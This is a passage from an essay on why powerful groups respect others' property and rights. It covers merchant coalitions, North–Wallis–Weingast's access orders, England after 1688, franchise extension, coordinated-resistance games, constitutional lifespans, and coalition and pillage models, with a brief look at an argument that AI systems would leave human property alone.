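The Maghribis eventually became outsiders themselves. In Reason's account, a ruler barred non-Muslims from the trade between Egypt and the Far East, and the group then faded into the wider Jewish community. Edwards and Ogilvie write that the Karimis, an association of Muslim merchants, obtained a legal monopoly over much of Egypt's trade at the beginning of the thirteenth century. They also say European naval power pushed Jewish and Muslim merchants out of the western Mediterranean. An embargo would not have helped much by then, since the ruler had other merchants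 to trade with.

### People with no future trade

Someone with no future trade to lose can't offer a merchant any security. Greif notes that agents seem to have cheated when they held an unusually large sum or had other plans for their lives. In one case, a trader named Abraham sent his brother to Fustat with goods to sell, and the brother became a student of an alchemist. Because he expected to make gold, he had no reason to fear a boycott by merchants. Merchants who knew in advance that a boycott wouldn't deter an agent would refuse to hire him, and they would refuse an honest pauper for the same reason.

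A merchant who cheats someone with no future trade to offer loses nothing directly. Other merchants might still shun the cheat if they took the theft as a sign of bad character. In Greif's model they have no such reason, because all agents are equally willing to steal when they gain by it. A thief is risky to hire in that model because other members have stopped hiring him, and they stop only if their custom counts the victim among those nobody may rob. Reputation alone therefore doesn't protect someone who can neither reward nor punish the strong. He also needs the group to extend its rule to him, or an insider to take up his case.

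The dead are the plainest example in the Geniza. When an agent died abroad with other people's goods, the law required a court to settle the estate. Greif counts 13 such cases against six disputes over agents' conduct. Merchants evidently did not rely on reputation alone to settle estates. If Greif and Gil are right, the money that Abun supposedly took also came from an estate. Its owner could no longer hire anyone or write a letter of complaint, but his son Hayyim was in the trade, and Abun was writing to Hayyim to defend himself.

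## Why elites come to accept impersonal rules

European rulers used to sell guilds and trading companies the exclusive right to deal in certain goods. After 1844, people in Britain could form a company by filing the right papers at a government office and no longer needed friends at court. The 1844 law was an impersonal rule, meaning one that applies to people by general category, regardless of who they are or whom they know. Many powerful families had profited from the older privileges, so their reasons for giving them up are not obvious.

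*Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) gives the most ambitious answer. Its account starts with armed men who don't trust each other.

### Peace among armed elites

Suppose two warlords are neighbors. Neither dares to disarm, because the other could then kill him. But they can divide the land between them and recognize each other's half. If peasants and traders produce more when nobody is burning their crops, each warlord collects more in peace than in war. This difference is the rent from peace, and it gives each a reason to believe the other will not attack.

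Suppose two warlords each collect 10 a year in peace and 4 in war, and a surprise attack would bring the attacker 30 in the year he makes it. By the formula for repeated dealings, peace can last if both have a discount factor of at least 20/26, or about 0.77. If anyone may set up a market or a mill, and the competition cuts each warlord's peacetime income to 5, the threshold rises to 25/26, or about 0.96, so even fairly patient warlords may fight. Monopolies and offices closed to outsiders make a society poorer, but they also give warlords a reason to keep the peace by protecting the income they would lose in a war.

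The warlords need priests, judges and merchants to help them collect and distribute these rents, and each helper gets a privilege that would disappear if the coalition broke up. One of the most valuable privileges is permission to form an organization that the state will support, for example by enforcing its contracts. North, Wallis and Weingast call a society that keeps the peace this way a limited access order, and they estimated in 2009 that 85% of the world's people lived in one. The rest lived in open access orders, where anyone who meets impersonal conditions may form organizations, trade and compete for office.

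In a limited access order, privileges have to match military strength. A faction that gains soldiers will demand a larger share, and if the factions misjudge each other's strength, they may go to war before they agree on a new division. Peasants have no part in this bargaining, although their work produces most of what the elites divide.

### From privileges to rights

A personal privilege is worth less than a right. If a count may collect a toll only because the king likes him, he can't sell the toll for much, since the king may not like the buyer. If every count holds his tolls on the same terms and a court enforces those terms, all the tolls gain value, and a count can borrow against his. Elites can therefore profit from turning their privileges into rights, even if they don't care about anyone else's rights.

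North, Wallis and Weingast list three "doorstep conditions" that make impersonal dealings among elites possible on a large scale. The powerful must be subject to law in their disputes with each other. They must have organizations that outlive their members, because a bank that survives its founders can make promises for fifty years, while a partnership has to reorganize when a partner dies. And the political authorities must have unified control of the military, so that a merchant no longer needs an ally with troops in case fighting breaks out.

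Once a right no longer depends on who holds it, extending it to more people is fairly easy and may also be profitable. A company that can sell shares to anyone will raise more money than one that can sell only to nobles. North, Wallis and Weingast therefore doubt that elites give anything up when they open access to others. But they add that elites only sometimes have this incentive, and that a society can meet all three conditions without opening access.

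Once a government controls all the soldiers, it could rob everyone. In an open access order, new firms and parties keep forming outside the government's control, and they can back an opponent if the government abuses its power. Ordinary people benefit only if they can organize and have labor, savings, spending or votes that competing firms and parties want.

### England after 1688

Twenty years before co-writing the book, North and Weingast (1989) worked out the English case in *Constitutions and Commitment*. The paper describes the Stuart kings of the seventeenth century as unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, which the lenders got back only in 1628. In 1640 the government of his son Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London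 for safety.

A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay. But he may care much less about future loans when a war threatens his throne, and wartime is also when kings most need to borrow. Suppose being able to borrow is worth 10 a year to him, starting next year, and defaulting today would save him 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, his future credit is worth 90, so he repays. If an invasion lowers his discount factor to 0.6, the same credit is worth only 15, so he defaults.

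After James II's opponents drove him out in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary under new rules. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer fire judges who ruled against it. Since Parliament represented wealth holders, the king couldn't default without the approval of people who stood to lose from it.

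North and Weingast give two reasons why the king kept to this settlement. The threat to remove him was credible, because his opponents had removed two kings within forty years and beheaded one. Parliament also voted him enough taxes to fight France, which he badly wanted to do.

Parliament could in principle have started seizing people's property itself, but only the Crown could propose spending, and the courts were independent. The ruling Whigs also drew their support from commercial interests that wanted the government to leave them alone. These obstacles protected people with property better than they protected everyone else. Parliament secured its loans with customs duties, excise taxes and a duty on coal, so people who had no say in the borrowing helped pay for it.

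The 1989 article and the 2009 book seem to conflict about armies. North and Weingast think England might have become absolutist, like France or Spain, if the Crown had had a standing army, whereas in the book, unified control of the military is a condition for impersonal rules. Both can be right if impersonal rules also depend on who has that control. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

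### Whether lenders and landowners noticed

North and Weingast rest their case mainly on government borrowing. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720, while the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. This suggests that lenders had come to trust the government.

The interest rates are weaker evidence than they look. The series begins in the middle of a war, when borrowing is expensive. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, and Britain didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier version, they reported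 that the risk premium on British debt rose in the decades after 1688.

Sussman's *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited* uses the city government's accounts to show that the interest rate it paid fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, and that most of the decline followed a similar pattern in Amsterdam. A change in the English constitution can't explain a decline that began decades earlier and also happened in Holland.

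The economic historian Gregory Clark looked at land instead, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996). Buyers who fear that the state may confiscate land will pay less for it relative to its rent. A field that earns £5 a year sells for £100 when buyers want a 5% return. If they think there is a 1% chance each year of losing it, they will want about 6% and pay only £83. If the revolution of 1688 made property safer, the return on land should have fallen. Clark found no such fall around then, and concluded that property in England had been secure since at least 1600.

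That conclusion is too broad for some kinds of land. When a landowner with an estate under feudal military tenure died and left a child as heir, the Crown could take custody of both the child and the estate. Bottomley, in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, shows that this happened often, that the charges were arbitrary and often heavy, and that they reduced the value of such land. But the court that ran this system closed in 1646, so the revolution of 1688 did not end it.

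The growth in the amount borrowed is harder to attribute to other causes. The later Stuarts borrowed over a million pounds before they stopped payments in 1672, but this was far less than William raised in nine years. It seems most likely that the settlement persuaded lenders to supply large sums, though they needed decades of repayment before they would lend at low interest rates. It probably changed little for landowners who were already fairly safe. The English case is therefore good evidence that a ruler can bind himself to creditors who share his power, but much weaker evidence that binding him made everyone's property secure.

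### The vote as a concession to people who might revolt

Most English people had no vote in 1800, but by 1900 most men did. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites in Western countries gave up their monopoly on voting because they feared revolution.

Elites couldn't credibly promise to keep giving money to the poor, though that might have been cheaper than giving them the vote. The poor can't threaten a revolt at all times, and once the danger passes, elites have no reason to keep paying. Suppose the poor have a chance to revolt this year that won't return. Their discount factor is 0.9, and a revolt would leave them with 4 a year, worth 40 in total. Without a revolt, they usually get 2 a year. If elites offer them 10 this year, the poor expect payments to drop back to 2 afterward. The offer is then worth 10 + 18, or 28, so they revolt. If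 they get the vote instead, they can vote themselves 5 a year, worth 50, so they accept, and the elites avoid losing everything.

The vote matters most to people who will soon be weaker. Workers who could threaten a revolt every year might not need the vote, because the elites would have to renew the payments each time. This is the commitment problem again, but here the elites are the ones about to gain power.

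Elites may take the vote back once the danger has passed. Taking power from a majority that already has it is harder than ending a payment, but it has happened many times. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* extends the argument to Latin America, where countries moved back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. In their model, the poor are most likely to threaten revolt when they have little to lose by it, as in a recession. The rich lose more from democracy in very unequal countries, which gives them a stronger motive for a coup.

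History gives this theory some support. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in nearby France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Their rulers could see what had happened to their neighbors. But Democratic Audit also notes that large demonstrations often failed to bring any obvious reform. In Britain, the Chartists collected millions of signatures for giving all men the vote, and Parliament rejected their petitions three times between 1839 and 1848.

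To win the vote in this way, ordinary people must act together and be able, at least occasionally, to do serious damage. They don't need to be useful, since a crowd of unemployed men can frighten a government as much as a crowd of skilled workers if the army can't or won't disperse it.

### Equal punishment as a way to get more effort

Elites might also accept equality before the law even without a threat of revolt. *A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) models a society in which people put effort into things that benefit others because they want others to cooperate with them later and because they fear punishment. In the model, an elite that controls the means of violence exempts itself from punishment, so its members put in less effort than everyone else.

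Exempting elites from punishment also weakens ordinary people's incentive to work. Ordinary people work partly to keep the cooperation of others, and the cooperation of an idle elite isn't worth much. If elites face the same punishments as everyone else, they work harder, and ordinary people then have more to lose by shirking.

For example, suppose that elites put in 2 units of effort while they are exempt and ordinary people put in 6, and that under equal law both put in 8. Each unit of effort an elite member puts in lowers his payoff by 1. If each unit that ordinary people put in raises his payoff by 4, he gets 24 − 2, or 22, with the exemption and 32 − 8, or 24, without it, so he is better off giving it up. If each of their units raises his payoff by only 2, he gets 10 with the exemption and 8 without it, so he keeps it. The example leaves out what elites gain from each other's effort,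 which would strengthen the case for equality. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that equality is more likely when effort is more productive, when the elite is larger, and when ordinary people have more political power.

This kind of equality relies on a lot of coercion, applied to everyone. It also depends on elites valuing ordinary people's work. If more effort from ordinary people were worth nothing to elites, elites would have no reason to accept equal punishment to get it.

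The model shows that self-interested elites could prefer equality, but not that any real elite accepted it for this reason. A duke may also favor equal punishment in general and still want an exemption at his own trial, so someone has to be willing and able to convict him.

### Objections to the theory of open access

North, Wallis and Weingast describe their book as "a conceptual framework, not a formal or analytical theory", and they use history to illustrate it without claiming to test it. This is honest, but it makes the framework hard to prove wrong. The theory fits whether a country that meets the doorstep conditions goes on to open access or stays where it is for a century. The conditions also overlap with the outcome, since a country whose courts bind its most powerful people has already done much of what the theory is supposed to explain.

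In their survey of institutions and growth, Ogilvie and Carus (2014) prefer to ask whether a particular institution applies its rules to everyone or only to some group, because this is more precise than labeling entire societies. England in 1700, for example, had a fairly general rule about repaying people who lent to the government, whoever they were, but it also barred Catholics from public office. Calling the whole country "open" or "limited" hides this difference.

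The cases are also few. The book counts about 25 open access countries and follows the change closely in Britain, France and the United States. These three traded with each other, fought each other and copied each other's laws, so they are not independent tests. Others, such as Japan and West Germany, rebuilt their institutions under foreign occupation, so the interests of their own elites can't fully explain the change.

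Reversals are the most serious problem for the theory. Germans in the 1920s could form parties and companies freely and voted in competitive elections, but in 1933 the Nazis abolished every rival party within six months. A defender of the theory could reply that Germany had never met the condition about the military, because several parties had private armies. That is reasonable, but a missing condition is easy to find after a country has collapsed. The theory would be more convincing if it could identify such countries beforehand.

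### People covered by a rule made for others

Neither the rents from peace nor the prospect of more effort gives elites a reason to extend rights to people who have nothing the elites want. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, elites also have no reason to extend the vote to people who can't threaten a revolt. A party that can neither reward nor punish the strong is therefore safe only if a rule the strong made for their own benefit happens to cover it.

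People with little power can benefit a lot from holding the same kind of claim as powerful people. A widow who owned British government debt in 1750 could not vote or fight, and her savings were too small to matter much to the Treasury. She still received her interest because rich men with friends in Parliament owned this debt too, and the government had no convenient way to default on her alone. A laborer's family that grazed a cow on the village common by custom had less protection, because few members of Parliament depended on a right like that. When Parliament passed acts dividing the commons into private fields, many of these families got nothing.

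## Citizens acting together against a ruler, and how long constitutions last

The families who lost their grazing rights might have kept them if better-off neighbors had refused to accept the enclosures. Few rulers can govern when most of the population resists, so citizens could make everyone's rights safer by defending each other's. But resistance is dangerous, and people whose own property is not at risk may prefer not to join. Weingast (1997) modeled this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens.

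### A ruler and two groups

The ruler can wrong either group or both, for example by seizing their property. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. Resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) adapted the game for the laboratory. In their version, a ruler who robs a group takes 6 from it but gains only 3, because the seizure destroys the other half. If he robs only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other group to keep it quiet. Suppose also that a group loses 1 by resisting, whether or not it succeeds, and that the ruler loses 6 if both groups resist. The table shows what each party gains or loses when the ruler robs group A and bribes group B.

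| Who resists | Ruler | Group A (victim) | Group B (bribed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Only A | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Only B | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | −6 | −1 | −1 |

A wants B's help, since joint resistance would cut A's loss from 6 to 1. But if the parties meet just once, B does better by staying quiet whatever A does. A expects this and gives in, because resisting alone would add to its loss, so the robbery succeeds.

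When the groups meet year after year, they can defend each other. Suppose both groups expect to resist any robbery together, and a group that fails to help gets no help from then on. If B stays quiet while the ruler robs A, B gains 1 this year, but the ruler then robs B every year after that, and B loses 6 each time. If B resists, it loses 1 this year and the ruler leaves both groups alone from then on. B therefore resists if its discount factor is at least 0.25, and a ruler who knows this doesn't try to rob either group.

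Repeated dealings can also lead to a worse outcome. Suppose everyone expects the ruler to rob A every year and B to accept its bribe. Neither group can stop this alone, so neither gains by resisting. This outcome is at least as stable as mutual defense, since it holds at any discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, A loses 60, the ruler gains 20 and B gains 10 in bribes, so the three together are 30 worse off. B still prefers this to mutual defense, which would only let it keep what it already has. The ruler and B could end the arrangement, but both profit from it.

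Mobutu Sese Seko ruled the Congo for more than thirty years while its economy decayed. Cason and Mui cite research that treats him as an example of this strategy, which lets a ruler keep very wasteful policies because his subjects never all oppose him at once.

Weingast thought repeated dealings with the ruler could help citizens resist him together. Cason and Mui point out that repetition also helps the ruler, because he can remember who resisted. If B stands up for A this year, the ruler can rob B next year and offer A the bribe. Even members of B who hate the robbery of A may keep quiet if they doubt that A would stand up for them.

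Participants who played the ruler did target subjects who had resisted while receiving a bribe. Rulers chose divide-and-conquer less often in repeated play than in a single meeting, but still at least half the time. When the experimenters shuffled the subjects' labels every period so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted, bribed subjects became significantly more likely to resist. Letting the two subjects privately tell each other what they intended to do also reduced the robberies substantially, and the bribed subject's message mattered most. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of robbery and resistance when groups made each decision together.

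Nobody in these experiments risked prison, so real resistance is probably harder to organize. But the results suggest why private conversation and secret ballots matter to citizens, and why a ruler who relies on dividing them would want informers.

### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

In the laboratory, everyone can see when the ruler has robbed someone, but real citizens often disagree about what counts as robbery. A landowner may see a new land tax as robbery, while a merchant who has paid customs duties for years thinks landowners should have paid long ago. Weingast argues that citizens have difficulty resolving such differences on their own. A ruler can exploit this by choosing wrongs that half the population will excuse.

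A constitution can help citizens resist a ruler together by serving as a focal point. If it allows only parliament to impose taxes, the merchant doesn't have to decide whether the land tax is fair. He can see that parliament never approved it, and he knows the landowner can see this too. The text protects the landowner only by making each of them more confident that the other will resist. A precise limit does this better than a vague one, since people who agree that taxes must be "reasonable" can still disagree about whether a particular tax is.

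Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, add that a lasting constitution must lower the stakes of politics for both ordinary citizens and powerful elites. Their main example is the Takings Clause of the U.S. Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. An owner who expects full payment if the government takes his field has less reason to back a coup when his opponents win an election.

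However, a clear text does not make people willing to defend each other. Mittal and Weingast (2013) argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. A longer abstract of the paper specifies that self-enforcing democracy returned after the Civil War "for white males". In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Despite this clear rule, Southern states later used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most Black citizens from voting. For decades most white Americans, whose resistance counted but who were not losing their own rights, did little about it.

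Weingast also applied his game to England after 1688. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) disputes that clever institutional design solved a coordination problem between rival elites there. It instead credits the rise of agrarian capitalism, which produced elites who didn't depend on royal favors. The two explanations are partly compatible, because people with their own income are harder to bribe and so would be harder for a ruler to divide.

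### Elections as a signal for protest

A ruler can also govern badly without breaking any written rule. Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) models citizens who can remove such a ruler only if enough of them rebel. Each citizen knows how his own life is going, but a man whose shop is failing can't tell whether the ruler is to blame or whether his neighbors are equally angry. Suppose he gains 5 from joining a successful rebellion and loses 10 from joining a failed one. He will join only if he thinks the chance of success is at least two in three. If everyone waits to be that confident, a widely hated ruler can stay in office for years.

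A fixed electoral calendar makes this easier. If a ruler cancels an election or rigs it blatantly, all citizens learn of it at about the same time, and each knows that the others know. Fearon argues that they can treat this as a signal to rebel together. A ruler may therefore prefer to hold the election and leave office if he loses.

The signal is weaker when the ruler cheats secretly. According to *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, protests after elections are more likely and last longer when international observers have issued negative reports. This fits Fearon's theory, although observers presumably criticize the worst elections most, and some of those would have caused protests anyway.

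Mass protest may not be enough either. In Ukraine in 2004, huge crowds protested against a fraudulent presidential vote, and the supreme court ordered a new one. Huge crowds also protested in Belarus in 2020, but the security forces stayed loyal to the president and he remained in office.

### Why losers accept defeat

Parties that lose elections often have millions of supporters and sometimes friends in the army. The political scientist Adam Przeworski asked why they accept the result, a question that Good Authority's *why do election losers accept their losses* calls the fundamental puzzle of democracy. His *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* treats an election as a coin toss for power. Losers accept the result because they may win the next election, and winners hold that election because refusing could start a violent conflict.

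Suppose the winning party gets 7 each term and the losing party gets 3. Each has an even chance at every election, and the discount factor from one term to the next is 0.9. From the next election on, the losers expect an average of 5 a term, so accepting defeat is worth 3 + 45, or 48. If they fight, they have an even chance of ruling forever or getting nothing. Damage from the fight leaves a permanent ruler with 8 a term, so fighting is worth 40, and the losers accept defeat. The winners can expect 52 if they keep holding elections, so they don't want a fight either.

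If the winners change the electoral rules so that the losers have only a 10% chance at each future election, accepting defeat is now worth about 34, and the losers fight. A small minority with the same poor prospects might accept defeat anyway because it would almost certainly lose a fight, so its peaceful behavior wouldn't mean that the system served it well.

In a 2006 draft, Fearon objected that Przeworski's model doesn't need elections, since the parties could toss a coin to decide who rules. The objection is sound, but the two accounts are complementary. Przeworski explains why taking turns in power can be better than fighting, and Fearon adds how citizens can tell when a ruler has refused to take turns.

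### Income and democratic survival

*Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski, 2005) starts from the observation that democracy is fragile in poor countries and "impregnable" in developed ones. In the data then available, no democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, the year before its generals took power.

Przeworski's explanation is that people in a rich country have too much at stake to turn against democracy. Someone who lives comfortably after losing an election would gain relatively little from a dictatorship run by his own side and could lose a great deal in the struggle to set one up. A rich country can also redistribute more income before either the rich or the poor prefer to fight. The parties propose only what their opponents will tolerate, so he concludes that democracy can endure without a constitution.

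This conflicts with Weingast's view that citizens need a written or customary limit to coordinate on. The pattern for income is strong, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, since dependable limits on rulers may have helped make countries rich. The pattern also has exceptions. Przeworski (2004) himself notes that an enduring democracy emerged in India in 1947, when the country was very poor. And when Thailand's generals overthrew an elected government in 2014, the country was somewhat richer than Argentina had been in 1975.

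South Korea recently provided a test in a rich country. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens gathered outside, and within hours the 190 legislators who had got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party, so some people who might have benefited from martial law sided with the opposition. Yoon backed down that night, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The country's wealth may have helped, but so did a constitution that let the legislature end martial law by a majority vote. The vote was public, and the soldiers had to decide whether to ignore it.

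### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions don't last long. The political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the law professor Tom Ginsburg collected the national constitutions adopted since the American one took effect in 1789. An early version of the project covered about 760 constitutions with an average age of 16 years, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that only half last more than 19 years. By 2014, countries had enacted a total of 900 constitutions, of which 14 had lasted a century, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

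A few countries account for many of the failures. According to *Book Review* (2009), a review of the book, Haiti and the Dominican Republic alone have produced about 7% of the world's constitutions since 1789. The typical figures may therefore understate how long a constitution would last in a country with a calmer history.

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found that wars and other crises put constitutions at risk, and they regard ambitious presidents and prime ministers as a principal threat. They conclude in their book that good design lowers the risk substantially. Constitutions tend to last longer if many groups helped make them, and if they are detailed and easy enough to amend. But Norway's constitution of 1814, the world's second oldest in force, has none of these advantages. Ginsburg and Melton, quoted in The Local, describe it as the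 work of a small group, short on detail and very hard to change. The American constitution is also brief and hard to amend. Design seems to affect a constitution's chances of lasting without determining what happens in any one country.

### New texts and broken orders

A country can replace its constitution without disturbing anyone's property. Sweden replaced its constitution of 1809 in the 1970s, and Swedes kept their property. France has gone through two empires, two royal dynasties and several republics since Napoleon issued his Civil Code in 1804, and much of the Code's property law is still in force. A new regime usually wants taxes, loans and the support of property owners, so it has reason to leave existing property rights in place.

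A constitutional order can also collapse while its text stays in place. The Nazis never formally repealed the German constitution of 1919. In February 1933 an emergency decree suspended several of its guarantees, including the one for property, and in the following years the government stripped Jewish citizens of their businesses and homes. In Russia, the revolution of October 1917 ended both the political order and private ownership of land within days. The lifespan of constitutions is therefore a poor measure of how safe owners are, because it counts harmless revisions as failures and misses governments that ignore the text or rob only one group.

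Coups are a more direct sign of a broken order. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers seized power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. They also seized power in Madagascar in October 2025, after weeks of street protests, and in Guinea-Bissau that November, the day before officials were due to announce the result of a presidential election. An attempt in Benin failed in December 2025, when Nigeria helped the government defeat the mutineers. In Guinea, voters approved a new constitution in September 2025, four years after the coup that broke the old order. It allowed the coup's leader to run for president, and he won that December.

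Most of these countries are poor, as Przeworski's theory predicts. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, he denies that there is a worldwide crisis of democracy and notes that as much as half the population is always dissatisfied with what democracy produces. Dissatisfaction alone is weak evidence of breakdown. But a low number of coups in rich countries is only partly reassuring, since an elected leader can gradually weaken courts and opponents without a coup.

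### The chance of lasting a century

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long period. If an order has the same chance q of failing every year, its chance of surviving n years is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A median life of nineteen years corresponds to a q of about 3.6%. In *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years, which corresponds to a q of 4.2%. The last two rows of the table show the results for much lower rates.

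| Chance of failure each year | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (democratic constitutions) | 11% | 1.3% |
| 3.6% (all national constitutions) | 16% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every year and every country, and that the future resembles the past. Risk clearly differs across countries, and this changes the result a lot. Suppose half of all countries have a yearly risk of 1% and the other half 10%. About 18% of constitutions would then last a century, nearly all of them in the safer countries, compared with only 0.3% if every country had the average risk of 5.5%. A constitution that has already lasted a century is therefore probably much more likely to keep lasting than a new one.

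The risk to property is harder to estimate. If one in five constitutional failures led to widespread expropriation, and expropriation never happened otherwise, the yearly risk would be about 0.7%. Owners would then have a 70% chance of keeping their property for 50 years and a 49% chance of keeping it for 100. The one in five is only illustrative, and no single figure could fit both a bondholder and a member of a persecuted minority. But someone who wants a 90% chance of keeping property for a century needs a legal order with a yearly risk of about one in a thousand, and few countries have a long enough record to show that they meet this standard.

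### A group whose resistance makes no difference

Suppose Weingast's game has a third group, C, which is too weak for its resistance to matter. If the ruler robs C, he can give 1 to A and 1 to B and still keep 1 for himself. If A and B defended C, they would lose this money and spend effort resisting, and C could never help them in return.

A and B could still protect C if A stopped helping B whenever B failed to defend C, just as if B had failed to defend A, and B did the same to A. By the earlier arithmetic, this is also an equilibrium whenever their discount factors are at least 0.25. But A and B would both profit by agreeing to leave C undefended, and C could not stop them. So joint resistance can protect a party that can neither reward nor punish the strong, but only while stronger groups treat a wrong to that party as a wrong to themselves. Some would do so from conscience, as a few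 of the bribed subjects in the laboratory apparently did. Others would need to believe that a ruler who gets away with robbing C will rob them next.

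## Fear of being the next victim

People may defend a stranger's property because they expect the robber to come for theirs next. This fear could protect even an owner with no leverage, since his defenders would be protecting themselves. *The case for AI property rights* uses this idea to argue that AI systems would leave human property alone, and gives Alaska as an example. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. According to the essay, the main reason they don't is that Americans everywhere would stop trusting property rights, and the economy would collapse.

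The sums involved make this plausible. $1 trillion divided among about 340 million people is around $3,000 each. American households own more than $150 trillion, so a 1% fall in the value of their property would cost them more than the seizure brought in. But a homeowner in Ohio would expect such a fall only if she thought Ohio might be next. Seizing Alaska would worry her because Alaskans have the same legal rights as she does, and nothing obvious would stop Congress from moving on to another state. She might worry much less if the victims were people whose rights had always differed from hers.

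### Who is safe after the first victim

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyzes when members of a ruling group have reason to fear being eliminated next. In the model, each member has some amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can eliminate the rest, and the survivors can then do the same to each other. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop. Each member wants to survive and to have as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

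Writing P for a group's total power, a group S is stable if it contains no smaller stable group T for which

$$P(T) > \tfrac{1}{2}P(S).$$

A single survivor is stable, and one can work upward from there to larger groups.

Suppose three members, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could eliminate the third. But if A and B eliminated C, B would have more than half of the remaining power and would then eliminate A. A foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three survive.

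If all three have a power of 4, any two can safely eliminate the third, because neither survivor would have more than half of the remaining power. Equality therefore makes these three less secure than the unequal three.

Real politicians don't always foresee that they may be the next victim. In the 1920s Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Joseph Stalin push Leon Trotsky aside. Stalin then turned on them with Nikolai Bukharin's help, and later on Bukharin himself. Stalin had all three tried and executed by 1938.

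The model also applies to someone much weaker than the rest, though this example isn't in the original paper. Suppose a fourth member with a power of 0.1 joins three with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The three strong members are stable without him, so they eliminate him. They still have the same reasons to leave each other alone, but those reasons don't protect him, because removing him endangers none of them.

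A weak member can be safe if his power is enough to stop one rival from eliminating another. Suppose two rivals have powers of 5 and 5.1, and a third member has 0.2. Without the third member, the stronger rival would eliminate the weaker one. With him, nobody has more than half of the total power of 10.3, so the weaker rival needs to keep him alive. If his power were only 0.05, the stronger rival would have more than half of the total and could eliminate both of them.

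A member with no power is never safe in this model. If the others are stable without him, they can drop him. If they aren't, some smaller stable group among them has more than half of the power, and it can drop him along with everyone else outside the group.

Fear of precedent therefore protects the weak only when the strong could not safely stop after eliminating them, and that can depend on tiny differences in power. Four exactly equal members are stable, because if three eliminated the fourth, two of the three would then eliminate the other. But if the four differ slightly in power, three can safely eliminate the fourth, for the same reason that 3, 4 and 5 were safe together. This makes the protection unreliable, since a change too small to notice would remove it.

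### Taking wealth and leaving the victim alive

Robbers usually want property and don't need to eliminate its owner. The economist James Jordan modeled this case in *Pillage and property* (2006). In his model, any coalition can rob a weaker one with certainty and at no cost. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth, so each robbery makes the robbers stronger.

Suppose one owner has half of all the wealth and two others have a quarter each. The rich owner could rob one of them if the other stood aside, but he would then have three quarters of the wealth and could take the rest as well. The other small owner fears being next and therefore sides with the victim. The robbery fails because the two of them together are as wealthy as the rich owner, and he can't overpower them.

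Suppose two owners have 49% each and a third has 2%. The third loses everything, because the other two can take 1% each and end up with half each, at which point neither can rob the other.

Jordan also proved that every stable set, meaning a set of divisions of wealth that the balance of power can sustain, is finite. In his games, fear of further robbery can therefore secure only certain divisions, not whatever people happen to own.

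Even a large number of bystanders may not prevent a robbery. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) analyses a model in which power depends mainly on numbers, with wealth breaking ties. Robbers need a majority only among the people directly affected by the robbery. In a town of a hundred, three people could therefore rob two if the other ninety-five neither gained nor lost by it.

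In practice, nobody can be sure where a series of robberies will end, and this doubt may protect people who would be robbed in the models. Suppose ten powerful owners have 100 each and could rob a powerless owner who has 10, gaining 1 each. If the robberies then spread to the powerful owners, each of the ten would lose 60. They leave him alone if they think the chance of this is above 1 in 60. If he has 300 instead, each would gain 30, and they leave him alone only if they think the chance is above 1 in 2. Doubt therefore protects a powerless owner much better if he owns little.

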